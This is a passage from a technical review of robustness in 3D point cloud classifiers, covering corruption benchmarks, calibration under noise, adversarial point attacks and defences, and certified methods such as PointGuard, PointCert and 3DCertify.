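| PointMLP | 94.08 | 4.29 |

The network that was most accurate on full clouds was the least accurate on sparse ones. DGCNN and PointMLP did little better than random guessing, which would be right 2.5% of the time with 40 classes. Accuracy fell most steeply below about 160 points, so a benchmark with milder severity levels would not include this drop.

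A likely cause is the way these networks form neighbourhoods. The 20 nearest points make up 2% of a cloud of 1,024 points but almost a third of a cloud of 64, so a neighbourhood that covers the edge of a seat in the dense cloud covers much of the chair in the sparse one. PointNet++ uses spheres of fixed radius instead, but in a sparse cloud a small sphere may contain hardly any points.

Ben Jmaa and Chaieb therefore enlarged the spheres. Their LD-PointNet++ uses a radius of 0.8, which is wide for objects that usually fit inside a sphere of radius 1, and drops the hierarchy of increasingly large neighbourhoods. It reached 90.10% accuracy with 64 points. This shows that 64 points contain enough information to identify most ModelNet40 objects, so the other networks failed because of how they process the points.

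The comparison favours the new network, because its designers chose the radius by trial for sparse clouds and did not retrain the other four networks on thinned objects. Random thinning is also an easier test than distance, because it leaves points on every side of the object, whereas a distant car returns a few rows of points from the side facing the sensor.

### Removing the most influential points

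PointNet is vulnerable to stray points, so one possible remedy is to find and delete the points that most influence its output. Levi and Gilboa (2023), in *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing*, measure a point's influence by the number of pooled entries it supplies. In the toy network with points A, B, C and D, A supplies one entry, B supplies two, and C and D supply none, so their shares are 1/3, 2/3, 0 and 0.

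Levi and Gilboa define the network's focus on an input with N points as

f = 1 − H / ln N, where H = −Σ p ln p

and p is each point's share of the influence. H is the entropy, which is largest when all points have equal shares. Focus is therefore 0 when influence is spread evenly and 1 when a single point has all of it. The toy cloud has a focus of 0.54. Adding a stray point at (0.95, 0.9, 0.8) would give that point all three entries and raise the focus to 1. On ModelNet-C, Levi and Gilboa found the same pattern in trained networks: extra points raised the focus above its usual range, missing parts lowered it, and accuracy fell in both directions.

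The refocusing method runs the network once to measure each point's influence, keeps the (1 − f) × N least influential points, and classifies the object from them in a second run. With N = 1,024 points and a focus f of 0.4, it keeps 614. The network has to be trained for this, since it must learn to recognise objects from points it would otherwise ignore.

The deleted points determined the original output, but they are critical to one trained network, and a network trained without them can recognize the object from its other points. Levi and Gilboa tested this by training one DGCNN on the 600 most influential points of each object and another on the 600 least influential. On clean objects, the two networks scored 91.1% and 91.0%. Adding random points reduced the first network's score to 43.2% and the second's only to 90.3%.

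Refocusing lowered DGCNN's mCE on ModelNet-C from 1.000 to 0.688, while clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.6%. Better training provides much of the same gain. For a DGCNN trained with WOLFMix, refocusing lowered mCE only from 0.590 to 0.560, and clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 91.4%. A user who can retrain the network would gain more from WOLFMix alone than from refocusing alone.

Li and colleagues apply the idea to pretrained models, which learn general features from large collections of 3D data before being adapted to a task. The usual adaptation, full fine-tuning, updates every weight and may overwrite features that made the model robust. Their method, point-selection fine-tuning, leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. It discards influential points, uses the rest to compute one extra input vector for each layer, and passes the resulting features through a small filter that removes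 remaining noise. For ULIP-2, a model pretrained on 3D shapes, images and text, it trains 2.4 million weights instead of 22.1 million.

ULIP-2's mCE on ModelNet-C fell from 0.863 to 0.530. Selecting points accounted for most of the improvement, lowering mCE to 0.656 without the method's other two parts. On ModelNet40-C, the mean error fell from 24.1% to 14.9%. The method works best against added points and noise. Error under occlusion remained high, at between 41% and 57% across the four pretrained models tested.

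Li and colleagues say they adopt Levi and Gilboa's refocusing strategy, but their published formula keeps f × N points instead of (1 − f) × N, without explanation. With 1,024 points and a focus of 0.4, that is 410 points instead of 614. Levi and Gilboa's formula deletes more of the cloud when a stray point dominates, whereas Li and colleagues' formula deletes less. Both groups report large gains, so deleting influential points may matter more than exactly how many are deleted, but anyone repeating the work should check the released code.

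### From synthetic objects to scans

All these gains were measured on computer-designed objects with artificial damage. Testing a model trained on ModelNet40 directly on ScanObjectNN scans would be more realistic, but Ren and colleagues point out that a drop in accuracy would be hard to explain. Scanned objects combine noise, clutter and missing parts, and a scanned chair may also differ in style from the chairs in ModelNet40, so any combination of these could cause the drop.

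ScanObjectNN-C, released in 2023, applies the seven ModelNet-C corruption types to scanned objects. Li and colleagues trained the same four pretrained models on clean ScanObjectNN scans and tested them on ScanObjectNN-C. The table gives mCE, where lower is better.

| Pretrained model | ModelNet-C, full fine-tuning | ModelNet-C, point selection | ScanObjectNN-C, full fine-tuning | ScanObjectNN-C, point selection |
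|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-BERT | 1.098 | 0.790 | 0.931 | 0.970 |
| Point-MAE | 0.983 | 0.704 | 0.895 | 1.014 |
| ULIP-2 | 0.863 | 0.530 | 0.777 | 0.685 |
| Uni3D-B | 0.746 | 0.566 | 0.801 | 0.702 |

Success on artificially damaged synthetic objects is weak evidence of success on scans. Point selection improved all four models on synthetic objects but made two of them worse on scans. It also lowered Point-MAE's accuracy on undamaged scans from 84.3% to 77.6%. WOLFMix was similarly inconsistent on scans. Ren and colleagues built RPC from the design choices that worked best on ModelNet-C. It beats PointNet++ on that benchmark, 0.863 to 1.072 (lower is better), but loses on ScanObjectNN-C, 1.326 to 0.969. The reversal is partly due to RPC's lower accuracy on undamaged scans, 74.7% against 86.2% for PointNet++.

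Even ScanObjectNN-C leaves out much of what happens to a real sensor. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their seven operations cannot faithfully reproduce real corruptions, because hardware varies and the possible combinations of occlusion and background are endless. The averages also weight every corruption type equally, although a delivery robot might encounter occlusion every minute and never encounter a sheared object. Every test object is already separated from its scene, and no benchmark here covers conflicting camera and LiDAR data.

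Random jitter is unrealistic because it treats all points alike, while LiDAR errors grow with distance and with the angle at which the beam strikes the surface. *ModelNet40-E* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2025) imitates this by placing a virtual sensor near each object. The standard deviation of the noise is (a + b × r) × (1 + c × (1 − cos θ)), where r is the distance to the sensor and θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface. With c = 3, a beam at 60 degrees has 2.5 times the noise of a head-on beam at the same distance. The simulation also adds a systematic shift to slanted surfaces and moves a few points to random positions, up to 8% of them at the heaviest setting. It does not remove surfaces that the sensor could not see, so it models measurement error more realistically than jitter does, but missing parts less realistically than the LiDAR corruption in ModelNet40-C.

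### Confidence under noise

Alonso and colleagues built ModelNet40-E to test confidence as well as accuracy. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × | accuracy − average confidence |

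where n is the number of predictions in a bin and N the total.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, grouped into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them (85%) are correct. The second has 40 with an average confidence of 0.60, and 26 of them (65%) are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the gaps don't cancel out because ECE uses their absolute values.

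Alonso and colleagues trained seven networks on clean objects and tested them at three levels of noise. The table gives results for four of the networks on clean objects and at the highest noise level.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean ECE | Heavy-noise accuracy (%) | Heavy-noise ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 91.61 | 0.056 | 16.21 | 0.642 |
| Point Transformer v3 | 89.47 | 0.044 | 43.84 | 0.349 |
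| PointNet | 88.86 | 0.063 | 33.79 | 0.427 |
| SimpleView | 85.62 | 0.080 | 63.01 | 0.239 |

Accuracy on clean objects does not predict accuracy or calibration under heavy noise. PointNet++ is the most accurate of the seven networks on clean objects but the least accurate and worst calibrated under heavy noise. SimpleView is the least accurate on clean objects but the best on both measures under heavy noise. The networks rank in almost the same order on accuracy and calibration under heavy noise, with only PointNet out of place. It is better calibrated than DGCNN, which has an ECE of 0.455, although DGCNN is more accurate at 36.99%. A less accurate model can also be better calibrated on clean objects, where Point Transformer v3 is about two points less accurate than PointNet++ but has a lower calibration error.

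SimpleView's accuracy on clean inputs is also about eight points lower here than in Ren and colleagues' tests, so its ranking may depend partly on how it was trained. Alonso and colleagues found that longer training generally raised accuracy but worsened calibration under moderate and heavy noise, most clearly for SimpleView.

Under heavy noise, PointNet++ seems to have been confident even though it was usually wrong, which is a dangerous kind of failure. Its accuracy was 16% and its ECE was 0.64. Since the networks' confidence errors were mostly overconfidence, these figures imply an average confidence of about 80%.

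An overconfident network's confidence scores are still useful if they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Alonso and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On clean objects, the seven networks scored between 0.87 and 0.91. Under heavy noise, Point Transformer v3 scored highest at 0.73, while PointMLP scored 0.52, which means its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

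Alonso and colleagues had added the noise themselves, so they could also check whether the models' confidence fell as the noise increased. Among correct predictions, a model's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the true noise level, with coefficients of 0.13 to 0.20.

### Objects from unknown classes

Every object in the tests above belongs to a class that the model saw in training. A classifier trained on ModelNet40 divides its confidence among 40 classes and has no label for objects outside them. If it is given a wheelchair, it has to choose the closest label, perhaps "chair". Calibration on known classes does not make its confidence in that label reliable, because all 40 labels are wrong for a wheelchair.

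The simplest safeguard is a confidence threshold. The system accepts a label if its confidence is at least 0.7, for example, and otherwise reports an unknown object. If 85 of 100 known objects and 20 of 100 unknown objects pass the threshold, the system correctly rejects 80 unknown objects but also rejects 15 known ones. A higher threshold rejects more of both. AUROC can summarise this trade-off over all thresholds, as the probability that a random unknown object has lower confidence than a random known one.

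Alliegro, Cappio Borlino and Tommasi introduced 3DOS, a benchmark for this task, in 2022. It withholds some classes from training and includes them in the test. In one setting both training and test objects are computer-designed, in another both are scans, and in a third the model trains on computer-designed objects and is tested on scans. The third setting is closest to how a developer with few labelled scans would work. In that setting, even a familiar chair may look unusual because its scan is cluttered or incomplete, so a detector that reacts to anything unusual will reject known objects along with unknown ones.

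In the ModelNet40-E tests, noise made confidence a much poorer guide to errors, even among 40 known classes. Confidence thresholds are also used to reject unknown objects, so a threshold chosen on clean objects could accept many more unknown objects as known once the sensor becomes noisy. Alonso and colleagues included no unknown classes, so they did not measure this effect.

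## Tests with deliberately altered point clouds

Random damage is seldom the most harmful change to a point cloud, but an attacker who has the network's weights can search for that change. The attacker uses the gradient to find the direction to move each point that lowers the correct class's score fastest, moves the points slightly that way, and repeats until the predicted label changes. An attacker can also add or remove points.

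Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, wrote the search as an optimisation problem:

minimise L(x′) + λ × D(x, x′)

Here x is the original cloud and x′ is the altered one. L measures how far the network is from returning the label the attacker wants, and falls to zero once the network returns that label. D is the size of the change, and λ sets the balance between L and D. These attacks are targeted: the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the network should return. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label counts as success.

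### Chamfer and Hausdorff distance

Because point clouds have no fixed order and may differ in their number of points, researchers usually compare each point with the nearest point in the other cloud. If d(p, Q) is the distance from a point p to the nearest point of a cloud Q, the two common measures are

Chamfer(P, Q) = (1/|P|) Σ d(p, Q) + (1/|Q|) Σ d(q, P)

Hausdorff(P, Q) = max { max d(p, Q), max d(q, P) }

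where p runs over all points of P, q over all points of Q, and |P| is the number of points in P. Chamfer distance averages the gaps between the clouds, while Hausdorff distance is the single largest gap.

For example, take ten points in a straight row, one unit apart.

| Change | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|
| Move all ten points sideways by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Move the end point sideways by 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
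| Delete the end point | 0.1 | 1 |

The first two changes have the same Chamfer distance, although the first is barely visible and the second leaves a point in empty space. The Hausdorff distance is ten times as large for the second change, but it would have the same value if five points had moved that far instead of one.

Published values also depend on the version of the formula. Xiang and colleagues square the distances and measure only from the altered cloud to the original, so deleting the end point would score zero. This did not affect their results, because they never deleted points.

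### Early attacks and defences

Xiang and colleagues attacked PointNet with 250 ModelNet40 objects from ten classes, and tried to make it classify each object as each of the other nine classes. Moving existing points succeeded in all 2,250 cases, and so did adding scattered points. When they limited the change by Hausdorff distance, the attack added 88 points on average. With Chamfer distance it added 51, but some of these points were obvious outliers.

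*DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proposed cleaning the point cloud before classifying it. A filter deletes points that are unusually far from their nearest neighbours, and a network then adds new points along the surface. Zhou and colleagues reported that this undid 83.8% of attacks that moved points and 50.0% of those that added points, but only 9.0% of those that removed 200 points. Because the filter either keeps a point or deletes it, it has no gradient for an attacker to follow, which they considered an advantage.

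The missing gradient was easy to work around. In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) noted at each step which points the filter would delete and computed the gradient through the rest. This adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 0%, compared with 84.5% under an attack designed for an undefended PointNet.

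DUP-Net also failed against projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that moves every point slightly, keeping each coordinate within a fixed limit of its original value. Accuracy was 5.4% with a limit of 0.01 on objects whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1. Sun and colleagues also broke GvG-PointNet++, a defence that learns to ignore suspicious regions of the cloud.

They concluded that adversarial training was a better basis for defence. This method generates attacks during training and teaches the network to classify the altered objects correctly. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, combined training on several types of attack with other techniques and reached an average accuracy of 83.45% in a benchmark with nine attack methods. An average over a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of security, since DUP-Net also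 did well until someone designed an attack against it.

### The one-point attack

Other researchers tried to change as few points as possible. In *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020) made PointNet misclassify an object by altering 15 of its 1,024 points. Tan and Kotthaus moved only one point.

Tan and Kotthaus object to choosing critical points by whether they survive max pooling, because later layers may ignore what those points supply, as the classifier in the toy network ignores both entries from point B. They select points by attribution instead:

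1. Integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one, gives every point a score.
2. The attack selects the point with the highest score and fixes all the others in place.
3. It moves the selected point step by step to lower the score of the predicted class.
4. If progress stalls, it adds random noise to the point's position and continues.
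5. It stops when the label changes, or gives up when further steps no longer help.

The attack's success depends on both the attribution method and the noise. On PointNet, the attack succeeded for 98.7% of correctly classified test objects. The success rate fell to 82.5% with plain gradients used to choose the point, and to 56.1% without the noise.

A second version, the critical traversal attack, starts with one point and adds the next highest-scoring point each time the attack fails. The table gives untargeted results for both versions on ModelNet40. The Hausdorff distances are for the one-point attack.

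| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | One-point success (%) | Hausdorff distance | Traversal success (%) | Points moved in traversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.1 | 98.7 | 0.845 | 100 | 2 |
| PointNet++ | 90.7 | 99.1 | 16.1 | 99.5 | 6 |
| DGCNN | 92.2 | 90.9 | 1.69 | 100 | 3 |
| PointMLP | 94.5 | 52.9 | 1.90 | 99.8 | 13 |

Another of the paper's tables gives slightly different figures for PointNet, with a distance of 0.864 and six moved points. An earlier version of the paper claimed almost 100% success on popular networks, but that version did not include PointMLP, on which the one-point attack succeeds only about half the time. The attack is also much weaker when the attacker needs a particular label. On PointNet, it reached a randomly chosen label in 20.9% of attempts.

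These success rates are less meaningful because the attack leaves a point far from the rest of the object. ModelNet40 objects usually fit inside a sphere of radius 1, so the distance of 0.845 for PointNet makes the point easy to notice. For PointNet++, the average distance is 16 times the radius, which for a chair one metre tall would be about eight metres. The Chamfer distance is small despite this because it averages over all 1,024 points. For PointNet it is only 0.000864, and nearly all of that comes from the one distant point (0.845 divided by 1,024). The attack by Kim and colleagues moves 36 points on average, but its Hausdorff distance is 0.019, about 45 times smaller than 0.845.

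Tan and Kotthaus consider the shift acceptable because it averages about a quarter of the available range along each axis. However, the earlier version of their paper also includes a test in which simple outlier removal flagged 98.6% of the altered clouds and found the moved point every time. They concluded that the attack is not a serious threat and is more useful for studying how the networks work. An attacker who knew about the filter could try to keep the point closer to the surface, but the attack would probably succeed less often or need more points.

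They also tried the attack on an image network that reads handwritten digits. Changing one pixel within the normal range of grey values succeeded in only 1.2% of cases, but allowing impossible values, such as a pixel darker than black, raised this to 51.7%. So part of PointNet's apparent weakness arises because coordinates, unlike pixel values, have no natural limit.

### Pooling and reliance on few points

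To find out why one point can matter so much, Tan and Kotthaus replaced max pooling in PointNet with three alternatives and repeated the attack. They also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly attribution was spread over the points. The coefficient is 0 when all points have equal attribution and close to 1 when a few have nearly all of it.

| Pooling | Clean accuracy (%) | One-point success (%) | Hausdorff distance | Points supporting the prediction | Gini coefficient |
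|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 87.1 | 98.7 | 0.864 | 397 | 0.91 |
| Average | 83.8 | 44.8 | 2.96 | 719 | 0.53 |
| Median | 74.5 | 0.9 | 0.096 | 548 | 0.57 |
| Sum | 76.7 | 16.7 | 2.53 | 868 | 0.49 |

Tan and Kotthaus suggest that a network is more stable when its prediction depends on more points. Average and sum pooling fit this explanation, but median pooling does not. Its attribution is about as uneven as that of average pooling, yet the attack almost never works on it.

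The toy network suggests a simpler reason, which is that a single point cannot shift the median far. Its four points have the values 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 for the first feature, so the maximum is 0.9, the average 0.45 and the median 0.4. If an attacker moves point A until its value is 5, the maximum becomes 5 and the average 1.475, but the median stays at 0.4.

Median pooling loses this advantage when every point moves a little. Sun and colleagues trained PointNet adversarially with three kinds of pooling and attacked it with PGD, allowing each coordinate to change by up to 0.05. Accuracy under attack was 25.1% with sum pooling, 16.1% with max pooling and 7.5% with median pooling. Tan and Kotthaus found the opposite order for max and median, but they used networks without adversarial training, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a designer who chose median pooling because of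 the one-point results could end up with a network that is easier to fool with other attacks. Sun and colleagues' solution, DeepSym, sorts the values of each feature and passes them through learned layers. It raised PointNet's accuracy under attack to 47.0%.

In tests published in 2026, Alonso and colleagues, whose defence is described below, removed the 100 most influential of the 2,048 points in each ModelNet40 object. The accuracy of an ordinary PointNet fell only from 89.95% to 87.88%, which suggests that it does not depend on a handful of points to recognise an object. Adding 100 points in positions chosen by an attack reduced its accuracy to 11.59%. Four other networks also lost far more accuracy when points were added than when they were removed. As with random damage, badly placed extra points seem more dangerous than missing ones, even when an attacker chooses which points to remove.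 This is probably because a neighbouring point usually supplies nearly the same value as a lost critical point. The one-point attack combines the two changes, since moving a point removes it from one place and adds it in another.

### Manifold-Aligned Point Recognition

In *Beyond Defenses*, Alonso, Li and Li (2026) offer a more general account of fragility. The points of an object lie on a surface, or manifold. Small changes that preserve the surface's shape, such as sampling slightly different points from it, should have little effect on a network's features. Alonso and colleagues argue that networks instead amplify some of these changes, so that a tiny shift along the surface can change the features enough to produce a wrong label. They call this manifold misalignment. They define a measure of the distortion but report no values for it. They support their account only indirectly, by showing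 that training against the supposed distortion makes networks harder to fool.

Their method, Manifold-Aligned Point Recognition (MAPR), has two parts. It gives the network 17 extra numbers for each point, which describe local curvature and the arrangement of nearby points at four scales. It also makes a copy of each training object with a small random rotation and some jitter, and adds a term to the training objective:

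loss = classification loss + λ × D(p, q) / ( ‖Φ(X) − Φ(X′)‖² + ε )

X is the object, X′ is the copy, and p and q are the class probabilities the network assigns to X and X′. D is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and q are identical. Φ is the set of 17 extra features, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is largest when the prediction changes a lot but the local geometry hardly changes. Chowdhury and colleagues' training term also compares an object with disturbed copies, but it does not adjust for how much the geometry has changed.

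Alonso and colleagues tested MAPR on five architectures with eight attacks. The table gives accuracy averaged over the attacks.

| Network | ModelNet40, ordinary (%) | ModelNet40, adversarial training (%) | ModelNet40, MAPR (%) | ScanObjectNN, ordinary (%) | ScanObjectNN, adversarial training (%) | ScanObjectNN, MAPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 37.90 | 44.21 | 53.09 | 17.71 | 20.74 | 22.80 |
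| PointNet++ | 42.59 | 49.05 | 69.88 | 23.32 | 28.03 | 37.48 |
| DGCNN | 45.62 | 65.95 | 65.67 | 26.18 | 34.52 | 32.32 |
| CurveNet | 66.21 | 71.47 | 74.08 | 35.88 | 41.75 | 42.64 |
| PointMLP | 42.90 | 56.60 | 72.58 | 26.62 | 33.03 | 38.60 |

MAPR gained an average of 20.02 percentage points over ordinary training on ModelNet40 and 8.83 on ScanObjectNN. It beat adversarial training on every network except DGCNN, and took about half as long to train. Clean accuracy changed little on ModelNet40, but on ScanObjectNN it fell from 79.46% to 74.57% for PointNet++.

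MAPR's average advantage over ordinary training is smaller when every network also has a simple outlier filter: 9.2 points on ModelNet40 and 2.9 on ScanObjectNN. On ScanObjectNN, adversarial training then does slightly better than MAPR. A filter that needs no retraining therefore provides some of the same benefit as MAPR.

Averages also overstate how well any defence works, because an attacker would use whichever attack works best. Against the most damaging of the eight attacks, the five MAPR networks scored between 23% and 51% on ModelNet40 and between 2% and 14% on ScanObjectNN.

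None of the eight attacks was designed for MAPR. Several use the trained network's gradients, but the paper does not state whether those gradients also pass through the calculation of the 17 extra features. If they do not, the attacks were weaker than they could have been, as the early attacks on DUP-Net were. The extra features alone brought almost no improvement, which counts against the idea that they merely hide the gradient.

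On ModelNet40, an attack computed from a group of stand-in networks did more damage to all five MAPR networks than the corresponding PGD attack computed on the networks themselves. Researchers usually take this as a sign that a network's own gradients mislead the attacker, although differences between the two attacks could also explain it. The reported gains are best read as upper estimates until someone runs an adaptive attack with many more than the 20 steps used here.

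### Digital edits and real sensors

All of these attacks edit a stored list of coordinates, and a real attacker may be unable to make the same changes to a physical scene. A LiDAR sensor records a point only where its beam hits something, so adding a point eight metres from a chair would require an object there. The sensor also samples slightly different points on each sweep, so an attack that depends on exact coordinates may fail on the next sweep. Xiang and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they did not know how to add scattered points to a real scene.

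Another attack, which was intended to be more realistic, added compact shapes to the point cloud. Three small clusters of points made PointNet misclassify the object in 99.3% of cases, and three miniature aeroplanes, meant to imitate small drones hovering near the object, did so in 97.3%. With only one cluster, the success rate fell to 78.8%, and the cluster was more than half as wide as the object's radius.

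The attacks are less effective against networks other than the one they were designed to fool. Xiang and colleagues tested the clouds with shifted points on other networks. These clouds fooled PointNet++ in 3.9% of cases, DGCNN in 1.9%, and a second PointNet, trained from different starting weights, in 5.5%. The more realistic attack, which used three clusters, was less dependent on one set of weights and fooled the second PointNet in 48.3% of cases.

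Other changes are easy to make to the physical object. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, criticised existing research for concentrating on individual points and studied isometries, which preserve all distances within the object. Rotation is one example, since anyone can turn a chair without access to the sensor's data.

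The objection is strongest when researchers use digital success rates to estimate how likely an attack on a vehicle is. It is weaker when they use them to find flaws in a network, because some of those flaws cause errors even without an attacker. Real scans contain stray points, and PointNet also failed on most ModelNet40-C objects when the extra points were scattered at random. An intruder who can alter the data between the sensor and the network is also not bound by the physical limits, but would not need a subtle attack, since replacing the whole cloud would work just as well.

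## Mathematical guarantees of stable predictions

Accuracy under known attacks is only an upper bound on a classifier's accuracy against the most harmful change, since a stronger attack can lower the measured accuracy, as happened to DUP-Net. A certificate gives a lower bound because its proof also covers changes that nobody has tried.

Researchers summarise certificates over a test set as certified accuracy, the share of objects that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof succeeds for changes of a given size. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 objects correctly, a proof for changes to ten points succeeds for 70 of them, and the best known attack changes the label of another 10. Certified accuracy is 70% and accuracy under attack is 80%. Worst-case accuracy is between these two figures, because ten objects have neither a proof nor a known successful attack.

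PointNet's critical-set theorem is also a certificate, but it does not apply once a critical point moves. Later certificates cover moved points, usually by wrapping the classifier in a procedure that is easier to analyze.

### Voting over random subsets

If an attacker alters only a few points, most small random samples of the cloud will miss them. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) bases its certificate on this observation. It draws random subsets of k points from a cloud of n points, labels each subset with an ordinary classifier, and returns the most common label.

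Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b points from a. If an attacker modifies r points, the share of subsets that contain none of them is

q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

For n = 1,024, k = 16 and r = 10, q is 0.854. As a rough check, each altered point has a 16 in 1,024 chance of entering a subset, so the chance that none does is about (1 − 16/1,024)^10, or 0.854.

The votes of these subsets cannot change. In the worst case, the other 14.6% all voted for the winning label before the attack and all vote for the runner-up afterwards. The winner then loses 14.6 percentage points and the runner-up gains 14.6, so the label is safe if

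winner's share − runner-up's share > 2 × (1 − q) = 0.293

If the model classifies 70% of subsets as "chair" and 20% as "stool", the margin of 0.50 certifies the label "chair" against up to 18 modified points. Even if it classified every subset as "chair", the certificate would cover at most 43 modified points.

Other changes need smaller margins. Deleting ten points removes the votes of the affected subsets without giving them to the runner-up, so a margin above 0.146 is enough. When an attacker adds ten points, the original subsets make up 85.5% of all subsets of the enlarged cloud, and the other 14.5% could all vote for the runner-up. The winner stays ahead if 0.855 times the margin exceeds 0.145, which requires a margin above 0.170.

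The argument holds wherever the altered points go and however the classifier reacts to them, so it covers Tan and Kotthaus's one-point attack no matter how far the point moves. Liu and colleagues also proved that no larger guarantee is possible without assumptions about the classifier.

The choice of k matters a great deal, as the same calculation shows for ten modified points out of 1,024.

| Points per subset (k) | Subsets without altered points (%) | Margin needed |
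|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 85.4 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 52.3 | 0.95 |
| 256 | 5.5 | impossible |

Small subsets rarely include an altered point, but they also contain little of the object. A classifier can hardly distinguish a chair from a stool using four points, so more votes go to the wrong label and accuracy on unaltered objects falls. Training the classifier on subsets instead of whole clouds recovers much of the lost accuracy.

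PointGuard samples 10,000 subsets of 16 points, because 1,024 points have about 6 × 10^34 such subsets, too many to count every vote. It uses the sampled votes to calculate a statistical bound on the true vote shares. At the published settings, the resulting certificate has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong for each object.

On ModelNet40 objects with 2,048 points and k = 16, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 69.7% with 30 modified points. A known attack that modified the same number of points reduced an undefended PointNet's accuracy to 0%. Liu and colleagues also compared PointGuard with published results for DUP-Net. With 100 points deleted, DUP-Net's accuracy was 67.7% under one attack, while PointGuard's certified accuracy was 64.3%. PointGuard's figure is lower, but it is a guaranteed minimum for any choice of 100 deleted points, apart from the small statistical error.

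### Dividing the points into groups

An altered point can enter many of PointGuard's subsets. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by putting each point into exactly one group. It chooses the group by applying a hash function to the point's coordinates, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same coordinates. An ordinary classifier then labels each group, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

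An added or deleted point affects one group. A modified point affects at most two, the one it leaves and the one it joins. Each affected group can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The number of altered points that the vote can withstand is therefore

t = gap / 2 for added or deleted points, and t = gap / 4 for modified points,

rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the gap if the runner-up would win a tie. With 300 groups voting "chair" and 59 voting "stool", the gap is 241, so the label survives 120 added or deleted points or 60 modified ones. Nothing in this calculation is random, so the certificate is always correct.

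With 10,000 points per object and 400 groups, PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% on ModelNet40 when an attacker could alter any 50 points. PointGuard scored 0 in the same test, partly because Zhang and colleagues chose k = 256 to give both methods similar accuracy on unaltered objects. At that setting, only 27% of subsets avoid 50 modified points, and the proof requires more than half, so PointGuard could not have certified any object even with a unanimous vote. A smaller k would have certified some objects but lowered accuracy on unaltered ones. PointCert's 79% is not directly comparable with PointGuard's 69.7%, since 50 points are 0.5% of the cloud in the first test and 30 points are 1.5% in the second.

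The group count limits the gap to 400 votes, so PointCert can guarantee a stable prediction for at most 200 deleted points, or 2% of the cloud. A lamp post in front of a pedestrian can easily hide more than 2% of the points.

PointGuard and PointCert count altered points, regardless of how far each moves. A rotation of one degree or a little sensor noise moves nearly every point, and neither method can certify a cloud in which every point has changed.

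### Propagating bounds through the network

A rotation moves every point, but a single angle determines all the movements. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) uses this in a program called 3DCertify. For a given range of angles, the program calculates bounds on each point's position, carries them through the network layer by layer, and compares the possible output scores. If the correct class always scores highest, 3DCertify certifies the label for every angle in that range.

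The toy network from the first section can illustrate the method. Its point A is at (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), and the network returns "table" if the largest x value in the cloud is above 0.6. Rotation by an angle θ about the vertical axis changes x to x cos θ − y sin θ. Between −20 and 20 degrees, the cosine lies between 0.940 and 1 and the sine between −0.342 and 0.342, so A's new x value is

at least 0.9 × 0.940 − 0.2 × 0.342 = 0.777, and
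at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.342 = 0.968.

Max pooling returns the largest x value, which is at least 0.777 wherever the other points lie, so the answer is "table" at every angle in the range. At 60 degrees, A's x value is 0.277 and no other point exceeds it. The answer changes to "stool", so it is impossible to prove that the answer stays the same across ±60 degrees.

The upper limit of 0.968 is too high because it combines the cosine of 0 degrees with the sine of −20 degrees. The largest x value that A reaches is 0.922. Such overestimates accumulate over many layers until the calculated ranges of two classes overlap, even though the label never changes. A failed proof therefore does not show that the classifier is unstable.

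3DCertify reduces the excess with bounds that depend on the angle. For A, with θ in radians, x lies between 0.841 − 0.2θ and 0.9 − 0.2θ. These bounds are 0.059 apart, compared with 0.191 for the fixed limits. 3DCertify can also split a range of angles into small pieces and verify each one separately.

Max pooling causes the greatest loss of precision because any of the points might supply the maximum. Earlier verifiers often used a single constant upper limit. Lorenz and colleagues calculate a tighter limit for up to ten inputs at a time and combine the results. With 1,024 points and rotations of up to 3 degrees about the vertical axis, this raised the share of certified objects from 28.1% to 37.1%. With 64 points the share was 93.5%, so the lower share on large clouds is probably due mostly to the proof method rather than the network.

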